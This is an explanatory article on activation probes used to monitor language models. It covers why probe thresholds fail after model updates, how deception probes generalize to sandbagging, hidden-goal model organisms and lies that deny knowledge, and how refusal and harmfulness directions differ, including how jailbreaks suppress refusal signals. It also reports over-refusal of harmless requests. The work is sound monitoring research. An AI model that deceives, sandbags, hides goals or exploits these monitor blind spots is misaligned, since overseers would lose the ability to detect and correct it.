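# Activation monitors after a concept splits or a model changes

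## What an activation monitor reads, and how a concept can split under it

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model runs and raises an alarm when that state resembles one its builders have labelled as trouble, such as the model being about to deceive its user or a user asking for help with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind uses such monitors. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their results informed the misuse monitors in user-facing versions of Gemini, Google's main language model.

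Activation monitors are attractive mainly because they are cheaper than having a second language model screen every request, which could double the bill if the second model is of similar capability. A monitor needs only numbers that the first model has already computed while producing its answer, so the extra work is a little arithmetic. A monitor can also detect things the text does not show, such as that a model giving a false answer has the information to give the right one.

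A monitor is trained on labelled examples, which reflect one definition of the concept, and on the activations of one version of the model. The definition and the model can both change later while the monitor stays the same.

### From activations to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. An *activation* is the value of that sum at one layer for one token. It is a vector, or list of numbers, with 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and 5,120 in the two larger models that Tsatsos (2026) examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Each activation can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

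A prompt has many tokens and so produces many activations, which the builder of a monitor has to reduce. Tsatsos averages the activations from the last eight tokens of the prompt. Others use only the final token's activation or average over all the tokens. Kramár and colleagues worry that averaging over all the tokens of a long prompt dilutes a short harmful passage.

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property from activations. Most are linear, and a linear probe computes

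score = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each entry of x by its weight, adds up the products, then adds b. With only two dimensions, x = (1, 2), w = (3, −1) and b = −0.5 give 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5.

w defines a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far along that direction a point lies. As Tsatsos points out, movement at right angles to w doesn't change the score. An update can therefore move a model's activations a long way without affecting a probe, while a much smaller movement along w can ruin it.

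There are two common ways to find w. In logistic regression the probe turns its score into a probability, P = σ(w·x + b), where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The difference-of-means method skips the fitting. It takes the average activation of the positive examples, subtracts the average of the negative ones, and uses the result as the direction:

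w = μ(positive) − μ(negative)

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) applies this second recipe to deception under the name "mass-mean probe". The probe is simple and hard to overfit, but it doesn't account for how much the examples vary in each dimension, as logistic regression can. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on true and false statements and chose logistic regression because it generalized better from one kind of statement to another.

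The labels used to train a probe matter at least as much as how it is fitted. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. They placed the same factual statement ("The blue whale is the...") in the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one, and trained the probe to tell which instruction was in force. They also dropped the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe could not simply learn whether the statement turned out to be true. The probe is therefore trained to separate two instructions, and whether it also detects deception has to be tested on other data.

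When two properties always occur together in a probe's training set, the data don't determine which one the probe will track. For example, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a "truth" direction learned only from affirmative statements mixes truth with something that depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Adding negated statements to the training set separates the two.

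A model also usually encodes a concept in more than one direction. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained a linear classifier for deception, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated the process. They found about 20 directions that encode deception in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in larger ones. Two deception probes can therefore agree on one test set while relying on different directions, then disagree after an update that disturbs only one of them.

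Some monitors use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is called a *feature* and often has a human-readable label, such as "threats of violence". A monitor can track how strongly a feature is active, just as it would track a probe's score.

### From a score to an alarm

A monitor raises an alarm when its score reaches a *threshold*, which somebody has to choose. Logistic regression has a default threshold of zero, where the estimated probability is one half, but that default isn't chosen to keep false alarms at a tolerable level. Kramár and colleagues choose theirs on a validation set by weighing missed attacks against false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms over ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under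 Backbone Updates*, score harmless prompts and set the threshold so that at most 1% of them reach it.

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Its *recall* is the share it flags of the cases it is meant to catch. Either is easy to improve at the expense of the other, so the useful measure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. The rate has to be low because nearly all traffic is harmless. At 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day gets 10,000 false alarms daily.

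Researchers more often report *AUC* (some papers write AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has 0.5. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, Tsatsos derives that AUC = Φ(d′/√2). Here d′ is the distance between the two averages in units of that width, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

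That definition doesn't include a threshold, which makes AUC convenient for comparing probes. But AUC can be badly misleading about a monitor that is already running. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless prompts and 2 for harmful ones. A threshold of 1.645 gives a 5% false alarm rate and catches about 64% of harmful prompts. The AUC is Φ(2/√2), or 0.92.

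If an update to the model then lowers every score by 1, the order of the scores doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.92. But with the threshold still at 1.645, the monitor now catches only about 26% of harmful prompts. False alarms also drop, from 5% to about 0.4%, so the people who run the monitor would probably notice only that it raises fewer alarms. If the scores rose by 1 instead, recall would rise to 91% and false alarms to 26%, and they would notice the change. Moving the threshold by the same amount as the scores fixes the problem in either case. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) makes the general point that AUC measures only how the scores are ordered, while accuracy at a fixed threshold also depends on where the scores lie.

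This happens in real model updates. Shire and Kim trained a probe for harmful prompts on version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, and set the threshold for 1% false alarms. When they applied the same probe and threshold to version 0.2, recall fell from 0.738 to 0.365, while AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973, a change few people would investigate. An update can also raise false alarms, and the largest rise in their main comparison was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The worked example is simplified because it shifts every score equally. To account for their results, Shire and Kim had to allow for a change in the spread of the scores as well as in their average.

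AUC can also mislead when nothing has moved at all. Suppose a deception monitor has an AUC of 0.98 on outright false statements and 0.55 on misleading omissions, both measured against the same honest replies. In the test set, 90% of the deceptive replies are false statements and 10% are omissions. A random draw from the deceptive replies yields an omission one time in ten, so the pooled figure is a weighted average:

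0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.937

That looks like a good monitor with some noise. But if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that allows 5% false alarms would catch about 90% of the false statements and only 7% of the omissions, hardly better than the 5% that random alarms would catch. Pooled recall would be roughly 81%, which also looks respectable, so the gap is visible only when each subtype is reported separately.

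The 10% share also reflects the choices of the people who assembled the test set. If half of the deception in actual use were omissions, the same monitor on the same model would have an AUC of 0.765. A model under pressure to avoid detection, from training or otherwise, would tend toward the kind of deception that goes unpunished, so there is some reason to expect the share of omissions to grow.

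The simple average holds only because both subtypes are compared with the same negatives. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) explain in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* that if each group of positives has its own negatives, the pooled figure also compares positives from one group with negatives from another. In one of their examples, a score ranks every positive above every negative within each group, but ranks everything in one group above everything in the other. The AUC within each group is 1. If the two groups are the same size and each is half positive and half negative, the pooled AUC is only 0.75, because a quarter of the comparisons are between a positive from the low group and a negative from the high one. Among 35 methods for scoring a language model's uncertainty, they also found 66 pairs in which one method beat the other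 on each of four tasks separately but lost on some mixture of those tasks.

### Four changes that look alike

The general problem is older than activation monitors. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, named it "model splintering" in 2020. It occurs when someone defines a goal or a safeguard in terms of one model of the world, a finer model replaces it, and the old definition no longer determines what to do. The later *Reward splintering for AI design* says that most labels describe bundles of correlated features, and that splintering happens when those features stop being correlated. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP, Armstrong gave the example of a set of pictures in which every smiling face had "happy" written on it. The smile and the word always appeared together until an AI could write "happy" on faces that did not smile.

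An activation monitor can be affected when any of three things becomes finer: the categories people use, the language model's own representation, or the dictionary an interpretability researcher uses to describe that representation. The representation can also move without anything becoming finer. These cases need different repairs, and a falling monitor score is not enough to tell them apart.

**People refine the category.** Natarajan and colleagues divided "deception" into 16 types from an existing taxonomy, including bluffing, concealment, forgery and white lies. This did not change Gemma 2, so an existing probe would give every reply the same score as before, but researchers could now compare how well it detects bluffs and forgeries. Safety categories are routinely subdivided this way. For example, *AEGIS2.0*, a dataset for training content filters, has 12 top-level hazards and 9 finer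 subcategories. When a category is split, the remedy is new labels and perhaps new probes, and reverting to an earlier version of the model would not help.

**The model comes to represent the subtypes separately.** In this case the definition stays the same and the network changes. Ying and colleagues trained probes on plain true and false statements, then tested them on sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer for the one the user prefers. The probes reached an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, which had learned only to predict text, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Each model had probes trained on its own activations, so the difference can't come from using an outdated probe. Even 0.74 is not a good score, so the base models evidently already represented the two kinds of lying somewhat differently. Refitting the probe on the same plain statements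 would not help, since they contain no sycophancy. A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood in the study did well on each of them, so the chat model still had a direction common to them all, which the probes trained only on plain statements had missed.

**The representation drifts without the concept splitting.** Tsatsos measured the difference-of-means direction between safe and unsafe prompts in four base models, then again in chat and reasoning models made from them. The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees. On a test set whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, the old probes' AUC changed by no more than 0.027. If the two groups form round clouds of points, a probe that is 30 degrees off still keeps cos 30°, or 87%, of the distance between their averages. In the earlier example, with averages 2 apart, that would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.89.

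Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning, meaning further training on a narrower set of examples, often substantially degraded frozen probes. New probes trained on the updated model for the same category recovered most of the lost performance. This recovery is the best evidence that a concept has drifted rather than split, because a linear probe can still read the distinction, along a somewhat different direction. The evidence is good only if each subtype is tested separately, since a refitted probe can recover its pooled AUC and still miss the rare subtype.

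**A larger dictionary divides a feature.** A small SAE might have a single feature for days of the week, where a larger SAE trained on the same activations has one for each day. Researchers call this feature splitting. Only the dictionary has changed, though the split is easy to mistake for a discovery about the model. The model's weights are the same, so a linear probe on the raw activations works as before. A monitor built on the old "weekday" feature also keeps working as long as its owner keeps the old dictionary. But if someone installs the larger dictionary and picks the one new feature whose label looks closest to the old name, the monitor will cover only a single day, such as Monday.

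Actual releases often bring several of these changes at once. Successive releases of Llama Guard, Meta's series of models for classifying harmful text, changed both the hazard taxonomy and the representation, so Shire and Kim excluded them from their main comparison. If a probe did worse on a newer release, the cause could be a shift in the activations or a change in the labels it was trained to predict. To tell which, one would have to score both models against both sets of labels, which means labelling the same test prompts twice.

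## A general deception probe tested on particular kinds of deception

Dividing a category more finely doesn't change a probe's scores, but it can change the estimate of how good the probe is. Deception is the case researchers have studied most. Within about a year, published AUCs for deception probes went from nearly 1 to well below chance on some test sets, largely because researchers began testing the probes on kinds of deception that weren't in the training data.

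### Learning from honest and dishonest instructions

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, built the probe that most later work starts from. They trained it on activations from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, using the same plain facts after an honest instruction and after a deceptive one. Natarajan and colleagues later copied this method on Gemma 2. The hope is that the difference in activations reflects an intention to deceive, and that the same intention shows up when a model deceives in very different situations.

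The general deception probe at first seemed to work on particular kinds of deception. In tests that included Llama concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations, its AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms on ordinary chat, it detected 95 to 99% of the deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

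Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce the recall figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies, but the probe judges each reply by its average token score. When they set the threshold using the average scores of whole replies, recall on a set of role-playing lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

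Early results also suggested that the probe might partly detect text about deception, whether or not the text deceives anyone. Apollo Research's short summary of the work, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), notes that the probe fired far less on chat unrelated to deception. The probe also fired when the model honestly confessed to an earlier deception. A 1% false alarm rate on cooking questions and homework help is therefore a poor guide to the rate on honest conversations about fraud.

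### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether one pair of instructions was enough to train a probe for every kind of deception. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 23 pairs: one for each of the 16 types of deception in their taxonomy, and seven controls for harmless behaviour such as joking. The dishonest instruction for concealment is "Conceal how you know things or omit relevant context." The one for dishonesty under pressure tells the model to give the more convenient answer even if it is inaccurate. Another 34 pairs only rephrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty. The researchers trained a separate probe on Gemma 2 9B with each pair, and the training replies were always plain facts.

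Gemma itself wrote the replies in the ten test sets. Five of the sets come from MASK, a benchmark in which a model answers a neutrally worded question, to establish what it believes, and then faces pressure to say something else. The others include sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and a game in which the model has to convince a user of something.

The general probe, with the 2025 instructions, had a mean AUC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, and picking the best taxonomy probe separately for each test set gave 0.797. The gains from specialization varied widely between test sets. On the convincing game, the general probe already scored 0.984, and specialization added 0.001. On sandbagging, instructions about concealment raised the AUC from 0.518 to 0.657. The largest gain was on MASK's questions about known facts, where the probe for dishonesty under pressure raised the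 AUC from 0.374 to 0.697.

An AUC of 0.374 is worse than guessing, since the probe usually ranks the honest reply above the lie. Reversing its sign would give 0.626, so correcting the sign accounts for more than three quarters of the improvement on this set, though nobody would know to reverse it without labelled examples. One transcript suggests how this can happen. Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson whose job is to protect the company, but truthfully admits to known software problems when a customer asks about them. The general probe flags the admission, while the probe trained on instructions to lie outright scores it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the general probe flags breaking a role as deception, even when the role calls for lying.

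These scores may overstate the improvement someone could get in practice. The 0.721 probe was chosen by comparing probes on 150 labelled replies from three of the ten test sets, so the choice already used some examples of the deception it would face. The 0.797 and the 0.697 depend much more on hindsight, because the researchers ran every taxonomy probe on each test set and reported the best result. Selecting the best result inflates the score. For example, if 16 useless probes with independent errors were tested on 200 replies, half of them deceptive, the best probe would reach an AUC of about 0.57 by luck. This effect can't explain a gain of 0.323, but it could account for a fair part of the smaller gains.

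Natarajan and colleagues checked this in two ways. First, they picked the best probe on one half of each test set and tried it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. The rankings are therefore fairly stable, but a monitor's owner would still need labelled examples to find the best probe. Second, they generated a new test set for each of the 16 types, so they could name the matching probe in advance. The matching probe beat the general probe on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked in the top three on eight, compared with about three expected by chance.

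This is evidence that knowing the type of deception helps. But the synthetic sets came from asking the model to perform the named behaviour, with instructions similar to the training ones but worded differently. Lies the model tells without being asked to may look different. Many of the probes also did well on several of the sets, including the one on evasion, where the matching probe reached 0.999. Natarajan and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the probes share a general signal of deceptive intent.

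The 16 types are not all separate inside Gemma either. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The counterfeit probe's scores did not closely track those of any other probe, although its instruction to make up "fake sources or evidence" nearly paraphrases the forgery instruction to fabricate "details or evidence". People's categories of deception are evidently a poor guide to which probes will agree.

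When the researchers trained a probe on part of each test set, it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe can therefore use Gemma's activations to separate honest from deceptive replies in these situations. Two explanations remain for the general probe's failures. Deception may have no common representation, so that each kind needs its own detector, or a common representation may exist that training on plain facts under two instructions was too narrow to find. The within-set scores fit both explanations, since a probe trained and tested on one set can use whatever happens to mark the lies there.

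### When a lie and an honest answer use the same words

Kretschmar and colleagues released Liars' Bench in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 72,863 honest and lying replies in seven datasets, all written by the four open models under test. The benchmark counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it is false, and defines the model's belief as what it consistently says when under no pressure to lie. Probes trained on instruction pairs performed close to chance on most of the datasets at the threshold for 1% false alarms.

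*Beyond Liars' Bench* gives AUCs for four of the datasets on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with activations from about two-thirds of the way through the network:

| Kind of lie | Logistic probe trained on other data | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
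| Denying that it knows a hazardous answer | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The right-hand column is an optimistic upper bound, because those probes were trained on half of each dataset and also read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive.

In the dataset in the bottom row, Al Zami and colleagues found that 125 of Llama's 139 lies were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowing the answer, without reading any activations, ranks lies above honest replies with an AUC of 0.916. A probe that gives denials low scores will therefore have an AUC far below chance, whatever it has learned about deception. On Llama, the standard probe's AUC was 0.12 at an early layer. A similar probe at the middle layer ranked the same lies well but caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold.

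Al Zami and colleagues looked only at lies and true replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," so that wording could not distinguish them. They first tried difference-of-means directions from role-play, comparing the model playing deceptive characters with the model playing honest ones. At the middle layer of Llama, these directions separated the lies from the true replies no better than random directions did, even after the researchers added characters who deny what they know.

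They then built a direction that reflects whether the model knows the answer, rather than whether it is lying. They put the same scripted denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. This direction separated the lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth. For this kind of lie, a monitor may need to detect knowledge more than any intention to deceive. Testing only on outright falsehoods would give the monitor's owner no reason to suspect this need.

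### Whether the model believes otherwise

All of these tests depend on labeling replies as lies, which requires a judgment about what the model believes, and that judgment can easily be wrong. Cooney and colleagues audited the Liars' Bench dataset of hazardous multiple-choice questions, where a reply counts as a lie if the model picks a wrong answer under a harmful framing after answering correctly under harmless ones. Their checking model disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the replies marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. Some of the probes' apparent failures on this dataset may therefore be errors in the benchmark.

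Test cases also often come from *model organisms*, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a bad trait. A model trained to deny that it knows the user's gender might hold a belief about it and hide that belief, or it might have learned to produce the denial without holding any such belief. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found little evidence that the models hold the beliefs their lies supposedly contradict.

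So the researchers trained 13 model organisms of their own from two versions of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. These organisms write out private reasoning before they answer. In one example, the model is asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French. It reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asks directly, it reasons that it knows the user's gender, then denies knowing. The researchers kept only replies whose reasoning showed the belief. They also checked that the belief affected tasks unlike those in training, and the newer Qwen's gender organisms behaved as intended in 78% of such cases.

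Cooney and colleagues point out that this method is unavoidably circular. Proving that a model believes something it denies is a form of lie detection, so the test set can contain only lies that some method has already detected. The method also gives an unfair advantage to any detector that reads the written reasoning.

For comparison, the researchers made a set of prompted lies about trivia, using 64 different instructions or pressures to lie, and ran it on 31 open models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. Detection tended to be better on more capable models. But the instruction-pair probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 on the prompted lies to 0.52 on the trained organisms, where guessing would score 0.5. AUC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the loss came from a badly placed threshold. A second probe, which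 reads the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

Cooney and colleagues ran a further experiment to separate the effect of the kind of lie from the effect of training. They prompted the original Qwen 3.5 27B to keep the user's gender secret, without changing its weights. The instruction-pair probe still scored 0.50, so this kind of lie is enough to make it fail even when the model has not changed. The follow-up probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so its weakness on the trained version probably does come from fine-tuning. Anyone whose monitor fails on a newly trained model could run the same comparison.

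### Whether broader training data would help

In the clearest test of whether narrow training data is why detectors miss new kinds of deception, training on more kinds of lie did not help. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study on Anthropic's alignment blog, collected lies in 12 settings, including sycophancy, sandbagging and made-up explanations for an answer. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on half of the lie types to say whether it had lied, then tested it on the rest. AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the new ones, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning.

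When a detector transferred to another kind of deception, the two kinds resembled each other on the surface. A detector trained on denials of being able to draw with text characters also caught deliberately bad chess, since both involve claims of inability, but training on factual lies did not improve detection in role-play. Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the failures: the model may not have access to why it gave an answer, some of the "lies" may be reflexes, and playing a role may temporarily change what the model believes. Any of these would make the labels wrong or impossible for the model to learn from, and about a quarter of the labels did change when a stronger model reviewed them. The detectors were whole fine-tuned models, not activation probes, so the study is only indirect evidence about what a probe could find.

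Cooney and colleagues got a similar result with actual probes. Training on Natarajan's varied instructions lowered the median balanced accuracy across models slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. The variety was limited, though, because every reply was still a plain statement of fact.

A probe can also easily seem more general than it is. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies came from prompts that proposed a fiction game, and all the honest answers came from short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the game rather than lying.

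Broader training data does fix a probe's sensitivity to writing style. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models that scored at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles restored mean AUC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983. This shows transfer to new styles, not to new kinds of deception. Transfer between subject domains failed for a different reason, which Kumar traces to the geometry of the representation. A single direction reached an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and recovering the signal took five or more dimensions. A common representation of deception, if there is one, therefore may not be a single direction that one simple probe can detect.

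The difference between instructed and spontaneous lies matters more for monitoring, because most training data contains instructed lies and a deployed model would mostly tell spontaneous ones. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared them in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to fabricate or omit a fact, and others only gave it a reason to. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for unrelated directions. They are roughly 60 degrees apart, so they overlap substantially but also differ a good deal.

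Probes transferred better from spontaneous to instructed deception than the reverse. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached an AUC of 0.999 on instructed deception. On spontaneous deception, the best probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous examples. The gap was far larger when probes had to classify the type of deception. One trained on instructed examples correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions. One plausible reason is that an instruction to lie leaves its own trace in the activations, which a probe can rely on in training but which is absent in deployment. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can find those can also find the obvious ones. These results come from one model and machine-written scenarios, but they give a practical reason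 to collect spontaneous lies, even though these lies are harder to get.

Some of the failure may also come from how a probe uses its data. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* restricts probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a few principal components of the training activations (the directions along which they vary most). With the right components, the probes did nearly as well on three unfamiliar deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. Ordinary probes seem to rely on other directions, which encode surface features of their own training set. The right components are hard to find without labels from the new domain. When a language model chose them by reading the examples at either extreme of each component, the probes closed 78% of the gap on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

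Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for the narrow-data explanation in *Telling FIBS*. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, ranging from short chats to agents misreporting what their tools had returned. In nearly all the transcripts, the text itself shows whether the assistant's statement is false. They tested probes on agents that worked on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another. On SHADE-Arena, one set of these tasks, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987, and the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions reached 0.977. Performance was still rising when they had used all the training data.

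The probes also detected lies that a reader could not identify from the text. On eight model organisms that deny having a hidden goal, including seven from Cooney and colleagues, AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for one that underperforms at mathematics. These results are far better than one would expect if every kind of lie needed its own detector. On most of the larger models, an ensemble of linear probes came within 0.05 of a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once.

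There are some reasons for caution. The experiment on data quantity kept all 28 families in every sample, so it shows that more data helps, but not whether more kinds of deception would help on their own. On the hidden-goal organisms, the model's own preference for "yes" or "no" when asked if it had been truthful did as well as the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The method also relies heavily on such a question. Hollinsworth and colleagues usually append one to the transcript, fill in each possible answer, and compare the probe's scores. This turns many kinds of deception into one, a false answer to a direct question, which may be much of why the method generalizes. On the longer agent tasks, a general question gave too many false alarms, so they had to ask about "a hidden side task", which requires knowing roughly what to look for.

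Their target is also narrower than deception, because they try to detect statements the model believes to be false and exclude misleading statements that are true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) observes that many probes presented as deception probes in effect learn to detect lies, so this restriction probably applies to more probes than their labels indicate.

For outright falsehoods, narrow training data explains the failures better than the lack of any common representation. The results in *Telling FIBS* are hard to explain otherwise. Al Zami and colleagues also trained a probe on several Liars' Bench datasets together, and it did well on the ones left out, except for the denials of knowledge. Ying and colleagues' joint training on several kinds of falsehood also supports this explanation. The main evidence against it is the failure that Hopkins and colleagues report, but their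 training sets had about 5,000 examples each and noisier labels, and their models were smaller than the ones on which *Telling FIBS* did best. No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time. The question is still open for omissions and other misleading truths, since the largest dataset leaves them out and the evidence from Luikham is discouraging.

Broader data can't help when the model doesn't believe it is saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model organism to steer business customers toward a particular cloud provider and to deny it, while treating free-tier users normally. The probe flagged 94% of the false denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials when free-tier users asked about the same goal, perhaps because the persona active in free-tier conversations has no such goal to hide. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*,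 Haralambiev (2026) argues more generally that a misaligned model may have no inner conflict for a probe to detect. The evidence comes from small models on a toy task, where a model that justified its hostility as protective largely escaped detection.

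## A refusal detector when harmfulness and refusal turn out to be separate

Refusal looks easier to monitor than deception because anyone can tell from the reply whether the model declined, without judging what it believes. A detector can also produce a reading before the model starts its reply. It might warn that a request is dangerous, or that the model is about to refuse a legitimate one. These are different tasks, but researchers have often used a single direction for both.

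### The single refusal direction

That direction comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They read the activations at the tokens that a chat template inserts between the user's request and the model's reply, and used difference-of-means to get a candidate direction for each layer and token. They kept the candidate that best controlled whether the model refused. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when that direction was removed, and refused ordinary ones when more of it was added. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that such information could be dangerous.

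This recipe uses the labels "harmful" and "harmless", although the result is called a refusal direction. Harmfulness and refusal almost coincide in the training data, because chat models refuse nearly all blatantly harmful instructions and answer nearly all harmless ones. The average difference in activations therefore can't show whether the direction represents the harmfulness of the request or the model's upcoming refusal. Choosing the candidate direction by its effect on behaviour makes refusal more likely, but doesn't rule out harmfulness.

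### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At two points in the prompt, they checked whether these requests were closer to a cluster of harmful requests that the model refused or to a cluster of harmless requests that it answered.

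At the last token of the user's request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing tokens, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused started near the harmless cluster and ended near the refused one. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and, a few tokens later, whether the model will refuse. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

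Pushing activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed a test where the effects would differ. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, such as how to make a cake, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

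A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal. If so, a detector that reads this direction may be better at predicting the opening words of a reply than at detecting any judgment the model makes about the request.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) extends the comparison to reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the harmfulness reading at the end of the request separates harmful from harmless requests with a d′ of 5.01. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUC above 0.999. The cosine similarity between this reading and the later refusal reading is 0.16.

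That low cosine may come partly from comparing different places in the text. When Reblitz-Richardson computed both directions at the last token of the request, their standardized cosine was 0.977, largely because the examples used to build them overlap. Inside the model's written reasoning, it was 0.49. The cosine also varies by layer. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B it peaks around layer 12 and drops in layers 20 to 28. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) attributes much of the separation it first measured to harmless prompts with alarming words, which a small Qwen model refused 59% of the time despite a low average harm score of 0.23.

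The clustering of mismatched requests is better evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate concepts than any single cosine similarity. The causal evidence is weaker outside the original experiments. Reblitz-Richardson flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers by steering its activations along the harmfulness direction, but a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared under a stricter control.

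### Which requests each detector misses

Suppose a service receives 1,000 harmful requests, and its model refuses 950 and answers 50. A perfect refusal detector would flag only the 950 that the model refused anyway. As a misuse alarm, it would have a recall of 95% but miss every request that led to a harmful answer. A harmfulness detector that reads the end of the request could in principle flag all 1,000.

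This matters most for jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but some kinds left the harmfulness signal high. They built a classifier on the harmfulness signal and tested it on harmful requests that had used persuasion to get the model to comply. On Qwen2 it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3.

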